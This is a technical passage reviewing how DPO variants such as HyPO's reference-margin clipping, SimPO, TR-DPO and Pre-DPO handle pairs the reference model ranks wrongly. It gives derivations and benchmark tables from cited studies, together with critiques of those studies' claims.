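If a pair appears in the data with both labels, a hard constraint cannot be satisfied, because no policy can prefer each response to the other. The clipped loss still has a minimum for such a pair, and the location of that minimum shows how much of the reference's influence remains.

Take two responses, a and b, and let D be the policy's log-probability of a minus that of b. The same difference under the reference is −3. Half of the labels favour a and half favour b. A label for a makes this a pessimistic pair, so clipping sets the target for D to 0. A label for b reverses the roles. The reference margin is now +3, clipping leaves it alone, and the target for −D is 3. The two gradients cancel when

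σ(−βD) = σ(β(D + 3))

which means −D = D + 3, or D = −1.5. DPO settles at D = −3, the reference's own margin, and a reference-free loss at D = 0. The clipped loss stops halfway between them at any β. So when the labels give no reason to prefer either response, half of the reference's preference survives.

The outcome is less symmetrical when the labels are uneven. The next table gives the D at which each loss settles, for a reference difference of −40 and β = 0.1.

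| Labels favouring a | DPO | Clipped at zero | Reference-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −48.5 | −43.1 | −8.5 |
| 50% | −40 | −20 | 0 |
| 60% | −35.9 | −6.0 | 4.1 |
| 70% | −31.5 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| 90% | −18.0 | 20.8 | 22.0 |

When most labels side with the reference, clipping stays near DPO. When a large majority contradicts the reference, it ends up near the reference-free loss. This is roughly the behaviour that Yuan and colleagues wanted, although their description of a pessimistic reference as neutral isn't quite accurate. At 60%, the clipped policy still prefers b. Setting D to zero in the balance condition shows that a comes out ahead only if its share of the labels exceeds

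2/(3 + exp(−β|Δref|))

This threshold is one half when the reference model gives both responses equal probability, and it approaches two thirds as the model's preference for b grows. For DPO the threshold is σ(β|Δref|), which is 98% in this example.

The optimum of 8.5 that Yang and colleagues' formula gives for 70% agreement is also inconsistent with the table. They treat σ(β(Δθ − max(Δref, γ))) as the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response. The probability of the opposite verdict should then be one minus this, but the loss computes it from a separately clipped margin. At D = 0, the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.018, which add up to 0.518. Such a loss is no longer the likelihood of the labels under the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO's maximum-likelihood arguments don't apply to it.

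Few datasets label the same pair repeatedly, but the same balance arises among similar pairs that the network cannot tell apart. When the network can tell them apart, clipping removes the protection that DPO's fading weight gives when the label is wrong and the reference is right. HyPO keeps the weight at 0.5 or above until the policy prefers the response wrongly labelled as better. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify label noise in this way.

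### Clipping when a prompt has several responses

The meaning of the KL penalty suffers too. Suppose that raters prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, and that the reference margins on these pairs are −3, +3 and 0. These are consistent, because the margin between a and c has to be the sum of the other two:

log πref(a|x) − log πref(c|x) = (log πref(a|x) − log πref(b|x)) + (log πref(b|x) − log πref(c|x))

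After clipping, the three margins are 0, 3 and 0. In any language model, the first two would add up to the third, so the clipped loss is not DPO with a better reference in place of πref, and there is no distribution from which it measures a KL divergence. The responses also can't each have their own implicit reward, because at β = 0.1 the reward differences from a to b and from b to c add up to 0.3 less than the difference from a to c.

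This contradiction cannot arise if every prompt has only one pair, as in the paired version of UltraFeedback. Raising the chosen response's probability to equal the rejected one's, and rescaling the rest very slightly, then gives a reference with exactly the clipped margins. HyPO is DPO with this altered reference. The altered reference depends on the labels, unlike the fixed model in a KL penalty, so a developer who reverses a label also changes the model that the policy is supposed to stay close to.

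Clipping has a limited downside when each pair has a single label, because Δref then mostly regularises how updates are divided between pairs, and clipping preserves this regularisation on pairs that the reference ranks correctly. The developer does lose the theoretical account of where training would end if labels came in their true proportions.

### Offsets that do not depend on the sign

Other losses adjust the target without checking whether Δref is negative. The simplest adds a constant h to the target. When labels are evenly split, the loss is still minimised at the reference's margin, because h raises the target by the same amount whichever response is preferred. In the example with Δref = −3, the minimum stays at −3 for any h. But like clipping, a constant offset can be inconsistent across three responses. An offset of 10 from a to b and another 10 from b to c would require 20 from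 a to c, but the loss adds only 10.

ODPO, or DPO with an offset (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024), uses a larger offset when the chosen response scored much higher than the rejected one, which a preference label alone doesn't show. If the offset is proportional to the difference in scores, the three-response problem disappears, because the difference between the first and third responses is the sum of the two differences in between. But a pessimistic pair with close scores gets only a small offset, however strongly the reference prefers the rejected response.

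γ-PO, the method introduced in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, sets a target for each pair from the reward margin the policy currently has on it. Pairs with a large reward margin get a higher target, and ambiguous pairs a lower one. This protects against noisy labels, the main weakness of clipping, but it does not single out pairs on which the reference is wrong.

According to Yuan and colleagues, RainbowPO changes the reference itself by mixing it with an idealised policy that has the same margin on every pair. If the mixture averages the two margins equally and the constant margin is 5, a reference margin of −40 becomes −17.5 and one of +40 becomes +22.5. This makes pessimistic pairs less pessimistic but does not fully correct large errors, and it weakens the anchor on pairs that the reference ranks correctly.

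In AlphaDPO the reference margin has the opposite effect from the one it has in DPO. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, writes its loss as

−log σ(βΔ̄θ − [γ + κβ(Δθ − Δref)])

where Δ̄θ is the policy's margin in average log-probability per token and γ and κ are constants. (The method's name comes from κ, usually written α.) Training treats the bracket as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. A more negative Δref raises the target here and therefore increases the weight at a given Δθ. The bracket starts at γ for every pair and grows with progress relative to the reference, which counteracts premature satisfaction. But a pair that has moved from +40 to +60 gets the same increase in its target as one that has moved from −40 to −20, so part of the extra effort goes to pairs that were never wrong.

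### Penalising the reference's own answer

Sun proposes a correction that leaves DPO's margin term untouched and adds a third response. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable next token at every step. The loss then penalises the policy for giving this answer a high probability, but only while Δθ is negative:

DPO loss + λpen · f(Δθ) · penalty(greedy response)

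In the version that worked best, f(Δθ) is −Δθ when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and zero otherwise. Training treats it as a fixed number, so the policy can't reduce the penalty's weight by following its gradient. The penalty itself, borrowed from research on making models unlearn text, is

−(2/βp) log σ(−βp · ℓ − γp)

where ℓ is the policy's average log-probability per token on the greedy response, and βp and γp are constants.

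The switch depends on the policy margin rather than the reference margin used for clipping. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the penalty is initially active on exactly the pessimistic pairs. It later switches off for pairs that the policy learns to rank correctly and on for any that the policy comes to rank wrongly. These changes do not affect which pairs HyPO clips.

As written, the penalty can be much stronger than the DPO term. One example is a pair with Δθ = Δref = −40 and a 200-token greedy response with an average log-probability of −0.3. With Sun's best constants for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (all 1), the penalty pushes down the log-probability of the greedy response with a coefficient of about 0.27. The DPO term pushes on the chosen and rejected responses with a coefficient of β times the weight, which is 0.05 at β = 0.1. On the most pessimistic pairs, the loss may therefore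 mainly move the policy away from the reference's usual answer.

The penalty does not directly repair the ranking. It includes neither the chosen nor the rejected response, and DPO's weight on the pair still fades as before. If a model could adjust the probability of each response separately, lowering that of the greedy response would raise all the others in proportion and leave Δθ unchanged. In a real network, lowering the greedy response's probability also lowers the probability of similar responses, which helps if it resembles the rejected response and hurts if it resembles the chosen one.

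Sun suggests that the greedy response may be an undesirable habit of the model. It could also be a good answer, perhaps better than both responses in the dataset, and the model's wrong ranking of those two responses is weak evidence against it. Sun leaves it to future work to determine when to preserve such answers.

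## Training experiments: weakening, replacing or removing the reference

If the reference model holds back training on pessimistic pairs, weakening its influence should raise ranking accuracy, though it may not improve the trained model's answers. The simplest test is to lower β, which keeps the reference in the loss but lets the policy move further from it before the gradient weight becomes small.

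### Lowering β

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran this test on two SFT models, one built on Mistral-7B and the other, Tulu-2-7B, on Llama 2. They trained each for three passes over UltraFeedback and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of about 800 instructions on which GPT-4 judges a model's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. They are length-controlled, or corrected for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. Ranking accuracy is measured on UltraFeedback's validation pairs.

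| β | Mistral-7B: win rate | Mistral-7B: ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B: win rate | Tulu-2-7B: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57% | 43.5% | 8.50% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 49.5% | 9.38% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 51.3% | 9.96% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 54.4% | 10.46% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 7.86% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | 70.4% | degenerate output | 68.0% |

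Ranking accuracy rises with every reduction in β, as the theory predicts. The win rate first improves as β falls, then drops between β = 0.01 and 0.005 for Mistral and between 0.02 and 0.01 for Tulu. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model did best at 0.02 and broke down at 0.001. Scores on a benchmark of this size have a standard error of about one point, so the exact optimum is uncertain, but the breakdown is clear. The Mistral model with the best ranking accuracy gave worse answers than the one trained at β = 0.1, even though the latter ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly.

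We can roughly estimate how far the gradient weights fell in these runs by assuming that margins are normally distributed with the standard deviation that Yang and colleagues measured. Mistral's ranking accuracy then implies that the average policy margin rose by about 7 nats at β = 0.1, 20 at 0.01 and 33 at 0.005. The weights at these averages are 0.33, 0.45 and 0.46. The lower weight may therefore have hindered training somewhat at β = 0.1, but at the best setting a typical pair still had almost its full initial weight. At 0.005 the weight had fallen no further although the policy had moved much more, so the loss did almost nothing to slow the drift.

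Liu and colleagues examined individual tokens to find the cause of the breakdown. At small β, the policy gave a few tokens very different probabilities from the reference. Among common tokens, the end-of-answer token lost the most probability, so the models wrote longer answers. The KL penalty in DPO's objective applies to whole responses, so it can stay moderate while the probability of a single token collapses.

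### Removing the reference term

The same study trained the Mistral model with the plain reference-free loss, −log σ(βΔθ). At the best β, the resulting model had a ranking accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 60.5% for the best DPO model, but its win rate was 12.84%, lower than DPO's 16.25%. Its answers were on average twice as long as DPO's and 3.6 times as long as the SFT model's.

The best β for the reference-free loss was 100. Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to an RLHF objective with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. They suggest that the large β helps because high entropy prevents degeneration, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with the objective's optimum. At β = 100 and 70% agreement on which response is better, the optimal log-probabilities of the two responses would differ by less than 0.01 nats, and random strings would be nearly as probable as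 sensible answers.

The gradient weight is a more likely explanation. At β = 100, σ(−βΔθ) is almost 1 if the policy prefers the rejected response by a tenth of a nat, and almost 0 if it prefers the chosen response by as much. Training therefore keeps updating on each pair until the policy ranks it correctly, then almost stops. This addresses premature satisfaction about as directly as a loss can, but in this experiment it produced worse answers than DPO.

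A third loss in the study keeps an offset, but replaces each response's reference probability with the SFT model's probability of the same text without the prompt. Training with this loss gave a win rate of 13.63% and answers only slightly longer than DPO's. A text's probability falls with its length whether or not the model sees the prompt, so the reference may help partly by offsetting the effect of length.

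How DPO compares with other methods also depends on β. ORPO, a reference-free loss that includes an SFT term, scores 14.7% in a similar setting. It beats the published Zephyr model, which was trained with DPO at β = 0.1 and scores 13.42%, but it does not beat DPO at β = 0.01.

### SimPO and its two other changes

SimPO is the best-known case for dropping the reference. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define its loss as

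−log σ(βΔ̄θ − γ), where Δ̄θ = log πθ(y⁺|x)/|y⁺| − log πθ(y⁻|x)/|y⁻|

SimPO removes the reference, averages log-probabilities over the |y| tokens in a response and adds a target margin γ, which is the same for every pair. In four settings with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models, it beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical prompts, it led by 1.2 to 7.5 points. Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both methods and tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO, so a badly chosen β probably doesn't explain the gap.

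Extra weight on wrongly ranked pairs doesn't explain it either. In SimPO's Mistral-Base setting, β is 2 and γ is 1.6. If both responses have 200 tokens, dividing β by length leaves a coefficient of only 0.01 on the difference in total log-probability. The weight is then 0.88 at Δθ = −40, 0.83 at a tie and 0.77 at Δθ = +40. The loss therefore treats pairs with responses of equal length almost alike, whichever response the policy prefers.

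SimPO's lead is also difficult to attribute to the missing reference because SimPO adds averaging and a target margin. Meng and colleagues removed each addition from SimPO and later added each to DPO, which provides most of what is needed to separate the effects. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, in per cent. Mistral-Base starts from an SFT model and trains on UltraFeedback's own pairs, while Mistral-Instruct starts from a finished chat model and trains on pairs of that model's own responses.

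| Reference | Log-probability | Target margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (DPO) | total | no | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 |
| yes | average | no | 21.0 / 15.2 | 21.7 / 15.6 |
| yes | total | yes | 15.2 / 10.3 | 23.0 / 14.7 |
| no | average | no | 16.8 / 11.7 | 30.9 / 20.5 |
| no | total | yes | 11.9 / 9.4 | 19.1 / 16.3 |
| no (SimPO) | average | yes | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 |

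Two pairs of rows differ only in whether they use the reference. With averaging and no margin, removing the reference lowers the AlpacaEval score of Mistral-Base from 21.0 to 16.8 but raises that of Mistral-Instruct from 21.7 to 30.9. With a margin and total log-probabilities, removing it lowers the score of Mistral-Base from 15.2 to 11.9 and that of Mistral-Instruct from 23.0 to 19.1. On Arena-Hard, removing it lowers the score of Mistral-Base and raises that of Mistral-Instruct in both comparisons. The paper lists no hyperparameter search ranges for the modified DPO losses, so their scores may be too low, and it doesn't test DPO with both averaging and a margin.

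At least for Mistral-Base, most of SimPO's advantage over DPO comes from averaging the log-probabilities, since DPO with this change scores almost as well as SimPO. The chosen response tends to be longer than the rejected one in the Mistral-Base data, while the two have similar lengths in the Mistral-Instruct data.

This fits the idea that DPO's reference works partly as a length correction. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability under the trained policy on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with averaging. The reference removes some of the bias towards length, and averaging removes more.

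### Drift and lost abilities

Removing the KL penalty might let the policy drift further from its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the divergence was reasonably small under SimPO, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of pretrained models. However, they measured it on held-out chosen responses, and the policy's own responses may have changed more.

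Song and colleagues did measure drift on the policy's own responses. In their comparison, described earlier, adding to DPO a KL penalty on sampled responses reduced the drift and raised the win rate. They repeated each run with three random seeds. For Pythia-2.8B, the methods differed by about 20 nats in drift and 6 points in win rate, while the standard deviations were 3 to 4 nats and at most 2 points, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the differences. Plain DPO still had the reference in its loss, yet its policy diverged from the reference by 69 nats, which is at least 1.3 nats per token because the summaries had at most 53 tokens.

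They also tried both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training only its last four layers. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with the version that has the sampled penalty. On MT-Bench, a small set of conversations that a judge grades from 1 to 10, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the penalised version left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

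Mathematics suffered more in the SimPO experiments. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The average drop is 8 points with DPO and 11 with SimPO. DPO's reference seems to have reduced the drop somewhat for Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Base and not at all for the other two models. General knowledge, measured by the MMLU exam questions, barely changed with either method.

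Other settings had clearer effects. On Llama-3-Instruct, adding an SFT term to SimPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% in a run with better preference labels, but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 53.7% to 41.4%. Halving SimPO's learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ kept accuracy on a different version of the mathematics test at 77.0%, close to the original 78.5%, whereas the higher rate reduced it to 57.4%. The AlpacaEval score was again lower, at 44.6% instead of 53.7%. For this model, the learning rate had far more effect on how much ability the model kept than the presence of a reference did, although Meng and colleagues found that the rate made little difference in Gemma-2-9B.

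### Another model as the reference

A developer can choose a better reference instead of weakening the existing one. Liu and colleagues trained their Mistral and Tulu models using two stronger chat models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.55% and 34.40% on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reference model | Best win rate of the Mistral policy | Best win rate of the Tulu policy |
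|---|---|---|
| the policy's own starting point | 16.25% | 10.46% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 20.25% | 7.85% |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.37% | 11.17% |

Each policy did best with the stronger model from its own family. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar to the policy. Their evidence includes only one clear gain, since Tulu improved by less than a point with Llama-3-70B. Pairing Tulu with Mistral-Instruct, a mismatch, produced degenerate output at every β of 0.1 or below.

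In both successful combinations the best β was 1, at least 50 times the best value with the policy's own starting point as the reference. The gradient weight may explain this. When the reference differs from the starting policy, the relative margin no longer starts at zero. If the reference's margin on a pair is 10 nats above the policy's, the weight at β = 1 is almost exactly 1 and stays high until the policy's margin is close to the reference's. If the reference's margin is 10 nats below, the weight is about 0.00005 from the first step. DPO therefore raises the policy's margins to roughly the reference's where those are higher, and gets almost no gradient from pairs where they are much lower. This may be why the trained Mistral model scored so close to its reference.

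Premature satisfaction is most severe in this setting. Once the policy's margin on a pessimistic pair is a few nats above the reference's, the pair has almost no influence on training. The Mistral policy still got its best score in the study this way, so a model evidently doesn't have to learn to correct every wrong ranking to give good answers.

### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference follow the policy. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. The hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every N steps. The soft update mixes them in after every step:

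θref ← a · θ + (1 − a) · θref

where θref stands for the reference's weights and a is a constant between 0 and 1. (The paper writes τ for N and α for a.)

A hard update sets Δref to the current Δθ, so the relative margin returns to zero and every pair's weight to 0.5. For the pair with Δref = −40 at β = 0.1, the DPO weight has fallen to 0.12 by the time Δθ reaches −20. A reset at this point restores the weight to 0.5, and the weight at the tie (Δθ = 0) is then 0.12 instead of 0.018. In the simplified model of one isolated pair, this single reset cuts the number of steps to the tie by a factor of 3.4.

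With the soft update at a = 0.6, a reference that follows a steadily moving policy trails it by only two thirds of a training step, so all pairs keep a weight close to 0.5, whether or not the policy ranks them correctly. This removes premature satisfaction, but it also removes the extra weight DPO gives to pairs that move in the wrong direction. The resulting method is close to the unweighted one that degenerated in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

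Gorbatovski and colleagues designed TR-DPO to address a different problem, which is that DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one. This shifts probability to text outside the data. They suspect that the decline becomes hard to reverse once the gradient weight approaches zero, because the curvature of the loss vanishes too. In a toy problem, DPO made unseen sequences more probable, while TR-DPO made them less probable and the chosen ones more probable.

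On Llama-3-8B, TR-DPO had higher length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO. The base version of the model reached 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates, against 18.2% for DPO, and the instruct version reached 43.5% and 42.8%, against 40.3%. But Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the DPO scores from the SimPO paper. Their SFT model scored 8.5% before preference training, compared with 6.2% for the one in the SimPO paper, so part of the 9-point difference on the base version may come from a better starting model.

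Their experiments with Pythia models are better controlled, because GPT-4 compared TR-DPO's responses with those of their own DPO runs. Across three model sizes and two datasets, hard updates every 512 steps won more comparisons than they lost in five of six cases, and soft updates at a = 0.6 did so in three. With 500 prompts per case, most of the differences are within the margin of error. The largest difference for soft updates was 42.4% wins to 32.4% losses, with the 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's conversations. At 6.9 billion parameters, soft updates lost more comparisons than they won on both datasets.

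They also plotted quality, as graded by GPT-4 on 150 provocative prompts, against the KL divergence from the original SFT model. DPO and TR-DPO scored about equally at small divergences, but at larger ones DPO's quality declined while TR-DPO's kept improving for longer. Distance from the starting point is therefore a poor predictor of quality, since Song and colleagues improved their summaries by keeping the policy closer to its starting point, while TR-DPO improved responses and let the policy move further away.

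Soft updating should closely resemble DPO with a very small β, because both methods weight all pairs nearly equally and an adaptive optimiser largely cancels β's effect on the overall size of the gradient. Yet a very small β ruined the models in Liu and colleagues' study. Longer training may explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues made three passes in batches of 32, or about 6,000 updates, whereas the SimPO recipe that TR-DPO followed on Llama-3 makes one pass in batches of 128, or about 500 updates. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering β alone did not match TR-DPO on Pythia, so the two methods may differ in ways this approximation misses.

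### A reference from a first training run

Pre-DPO trains the policy twice. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, first train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO. They then discard the trained model as a policy but keep it as the reference, go back to the SFT model and train that with DPO on the same data. The reference stays fixed throughout the second run, and the gradient weight is

σ(β(Δguide − Δθ))

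where Δguide is the margin of the model from the first run. Because Δθ starts at the SFT model's margin, a pair's initial weight depends on how far the first run moved it. Suppose two pairs start at −40 and β is 0.1. If the first run raised one to −20, its weight in the second run starts at 0.88 and is still 0.12 at the tie. If the first run let the other slip to −50, its weight starts at 0.27 and would be only 0.007 at the tie.

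Pre-DPO therefore gives more weight to the pairs that the first run learnt and less to those it failed to learn, whereas clipping gives the second pair as much weight as the first. Pan and colleagues intend Pre-DPO to weaken pairs that conflict with the rest of the training, because they regard them as too difficult or unsuitable for the model. Some of those pairs will have wrong labels, and giving them less weight then helps. Others may reflect the mistakes of the SFT model that most need correcting.

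In experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, Pre-DPO improved on the existing methods by an average of 2.5 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 points on Arena-Hard. Pan and colleagues tuned the learning rate, β and γ for every method, which makes the comparison fairer. However, Pre-DPO needs two training runs where the others need one.

Liu and colleagues had already tried almost the same procedure on Mistral-7B in 2024, with less success. They started a second run from the SFT model, using their best DPO model as the reference. The second run scored 16.75% at its best β, again 1, compared with 16.24% for its reference model. At the other four values of β, it scored lower than the reference model.

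### Why pessimistic pairs remain

A reference that has already been through preference training should have fewer negative margins. By Liu and colleagues' ranking accuracies, the original Mistral model was pessimistic on 56.5% of the validation pairs, and the DPO model they reused as a reference was still pessimistic on 39.5%. Yuan and colleagues counted a share close to this, 45%, under their SimPO-trained Llama-3 model.

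Differences in length are one obstacle, because a chosen response can have a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one but a lower total. Suppose a chosen response has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 200, and both average −1.0 per token under the reference model. The reference margin is −100. If training moves the averages to −0.9 for the chosen response and −1.1 for the rejected one, the pair is correctly ranked under SimPO's loss, but the totals are −270 and −220, so the margin is still −50. Wrong or disputed labels are another obstacle, because improving the model need not make its rankings match them.

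Improving the reference's margins also achieves little if β rises at the same time. At β = 0.01, a pair with Δref = −40 has a weight of 0.40 at the tie. If a better reference halves the error to −20 but works best at β = 1, as the stronger references did for Liu and colleagues, the weight at the tie is about two billionths. Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by combining a SimPO-trained reference with clipping, which keeps the weight at the tie at 0.5 for every pessimistic pair, whatever the value of β.

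## Training experiments: pushing harder or less hard on pessimistic pairs

If pessimistic pairs need more weight than DPO gives them, clipping the reference margin should improve a model even when nothing else in training changes. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training an SFT version of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback twice, once with DPO and once with HyPO. Both runs used the SFT model as the reference, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and β = 0.01, and neither added a constant offset h, so clipping was the only difference.

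### Clipping alone

The table shows ranking accuracy on held-out pairs and two win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The middle row is a control: Yuan and colleagues added an SFT term to DPO to test whether simply keeping the chosen response probable would work as well. They tried five strengths for this term and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score.

| Loss | Ranking accuracy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
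|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 56.3% | 26.1% | 21.9% |
| HyPO, clipping only | 60.4% | 28.8% | 28.5% |

When the judge compared the two models' answers directly, it preferred HyPO's 55.9% of the time. (DPO's ranking accuracy is also 55.9%, by coincidence.) With about 800 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the result. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Yuan and colleagues describe only one run of each loss. In Song and colleagues' experiments, win rates varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

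The case for clipping depends on the win rates, because the higher ranking accuracy would mean little by itself. When Liu, Liu and Cohan lowered β from 0.02 to 0.01, their Mistral model's ranking accuracy rose by 6 points but its win rate hardly changed.

It is less clear that clipping helped by preventing premature satisfaction. At β = 0.01, the gradient fades little, so clipping acts almost like a constant multiplier on pessimistic pairs. Multiplying their weight by 1.2 might have worked just as well, but Yuan and colleagues don't report such a run.

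They also don't report clipping alone at β = 0.1, which would test their explanation much better. At that value, clipping raises the median pessimistic pair's weight at the tie from about 0.04 to 0.50, if the margins are spread as widely as in Yang and colleagues' data.

### The full recipe behind the 41.2% gain

Yuan and colleagues' headline result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. They obtained it with two further changes: a reference model already trained with SimPO and an offset of h = 10. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in per cent.

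| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 22.6 / 7.9 | 27.3 / 11.2 | 32.8 / 13.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 35.1 / 15.4 | 38.4 / 20.5 | 38.9 / 25.2 |
| Llama-3-Base | 24.3 / 23.0 | 30.7 / 30.1 | 34.7 / 33.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.9 / 31.5 | 46.0 / 32.1 | 49.5 / 35.2 |

The 41.2% is the mean of twelve relative gains, including gains in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Relative gains look large when the baseline is low. For example, Mistral-Base's rise from 7.9% to 13.9% on Arena-Hard counts as a 76% gain. On length-controlled win rates alone, the average relative gain is 30%, or about 8 percentage points.

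The recipe also beat DPO by 5 to 10 points in length-controlled win rate with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, with Qwen2.5-7B, and on a second preference dataset, HelpSteer2. It beat SimPO in all these comparisons too, though its length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Instruct was only half a point higher.

In an ablation on the two Llama-3 models, averaged over both models and both AlpacaEval win rates, removing the offset lowers the win rate by 1.5 points, removing the SimPO-trained reference lowers it by 4.1, and removing both lowers it by 4.2. Reverting to DPO, which also removes clipping, lowers it by 8.9, so clipping alone accounts for 4.7 of the 8.9 points. The offset adds almost nothing with the ordinary SFT reference and is useful only with the SimPO-trained one.

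The ablation lacks a DPO run with the better reference and the offset but no clipping, so we can't tell how much clipping contributes to the full recipe. Clipping would add nearly 5 points if the other two changes improved DPO by 4, but less than 1 if they improved it by 8. A substantial improvement from those two changes is plausible, because DPO with a SimPO-trained reference is a form of Pre-DPO, which gained 2.5 points on average in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

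In Yuan and colleagues' own comparison on Llama-3-Base, clipping alone also has a lower length-controlled win rate (28.8%) than SimPO (30.7%) or TR-DPO (31.8%), which updates the reference model during training.

### Mathematics and drift

Yuan and colleagues tested the trained models on six tasks that measure knowledge, reasoning and factual accuracy. They write that HyPO maintains or improves performance on all six relative to the baselines, but their GSM8K scores contradict this.

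| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 34.6% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 44.1% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3-Base | 50.3% | 54.7% | 50.4% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 74.8% | 73.5% | 71.3% | 70.3% |

HyPO lowers accuracy by nearly 3 points on average, compared with about 2 for SimPO and less than 1 for DPO. The test has roughly 1,300 problems, which gives each score a standard error of a little over one point, so most of the individual differences between methods are uncertain. Still, HyPO scores below the starting model in all four rows.

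HyPO nevertheless has the highest average over the six tasks for three of the four models. It does well on ARC, a set of science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On Llama-3-Instruct, for example, the ARC score rises from 56.4% to 64.4%. Such gains can easily outweigh a loss in mathematics when the scores are averaged.

Yuan and colleagues do not report KL divergence, so these results don't show how far the policy has moved from the reference. The extra weight that clipping adds should make it move further than under DPO. Measuring the divergence on responses sampled from the policy, as Song and colleagues did, would show whether it does.

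### Clipping in a second set of experiments

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a clipped reference margin as a baseline for their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the clipped version had a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for Constrained Preference Optimization. They give no score for ordinary DPO under the same judge, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether clipping helped.

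There are two rough ways to estimate DPO's missing score. In the paper's main results, which used an older judge, DPO was 1.5 points behind Constrained Preference Optimization. A similar gap under GPT-4.1 would put DPO at about 32%, far above the clipped version. Alternatively, Constrained Preference Optimization becomes DPO as its coefficient λ goes to zero, and it scored 26.5% at λ = 0.10, the smallest value tested. A similar score for DPO would be slightly above the clipped version's. Neither estimate is reliable, but both suggest that clipping does not improve on DPO.

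This is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' results on the same starting model. Judging by the averages in their ablation, clipping alone improved Llama-3-Instruct by about 4 points over DPO. A difference in β could be the cause. Yang and colleagues used β = 0.1 when they counted how many pairs violate their condition on the reference margin. If they also trained at that value, clipping would have raised the median pessimistic pair's initial weight from 0.50 to 0.96, compared with 0.58 at β = 0.01.

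Their main comparison includes 90% confidence intervals for Arena-Hard.

| Method | Arena-Hard | 90% interval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.9% | 27.2–30.4% | 25.1% |
| SimPO | 30.0% | 27.3–32.3% | 25.9% |
| Constrained Preference Optimization | 32.6% | 30.7–35.0% | 26.6% |

The intervals for DPO and Constrained Preference Optimization don't overlap, so the 3.7-point lead is fairly convincing as far as the evaluation goes, but the intervals don't cover variation between training runs. SimPO's interval overlaps with Constrained Preference Optimization's, and the differences on AlpacaEval are small enough to be noise. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, Constrained Preference Optimization reached 35.1% and DPO 34.0%. With about 500 prompts, a one-point difference is very weak evidence that either method is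 better.

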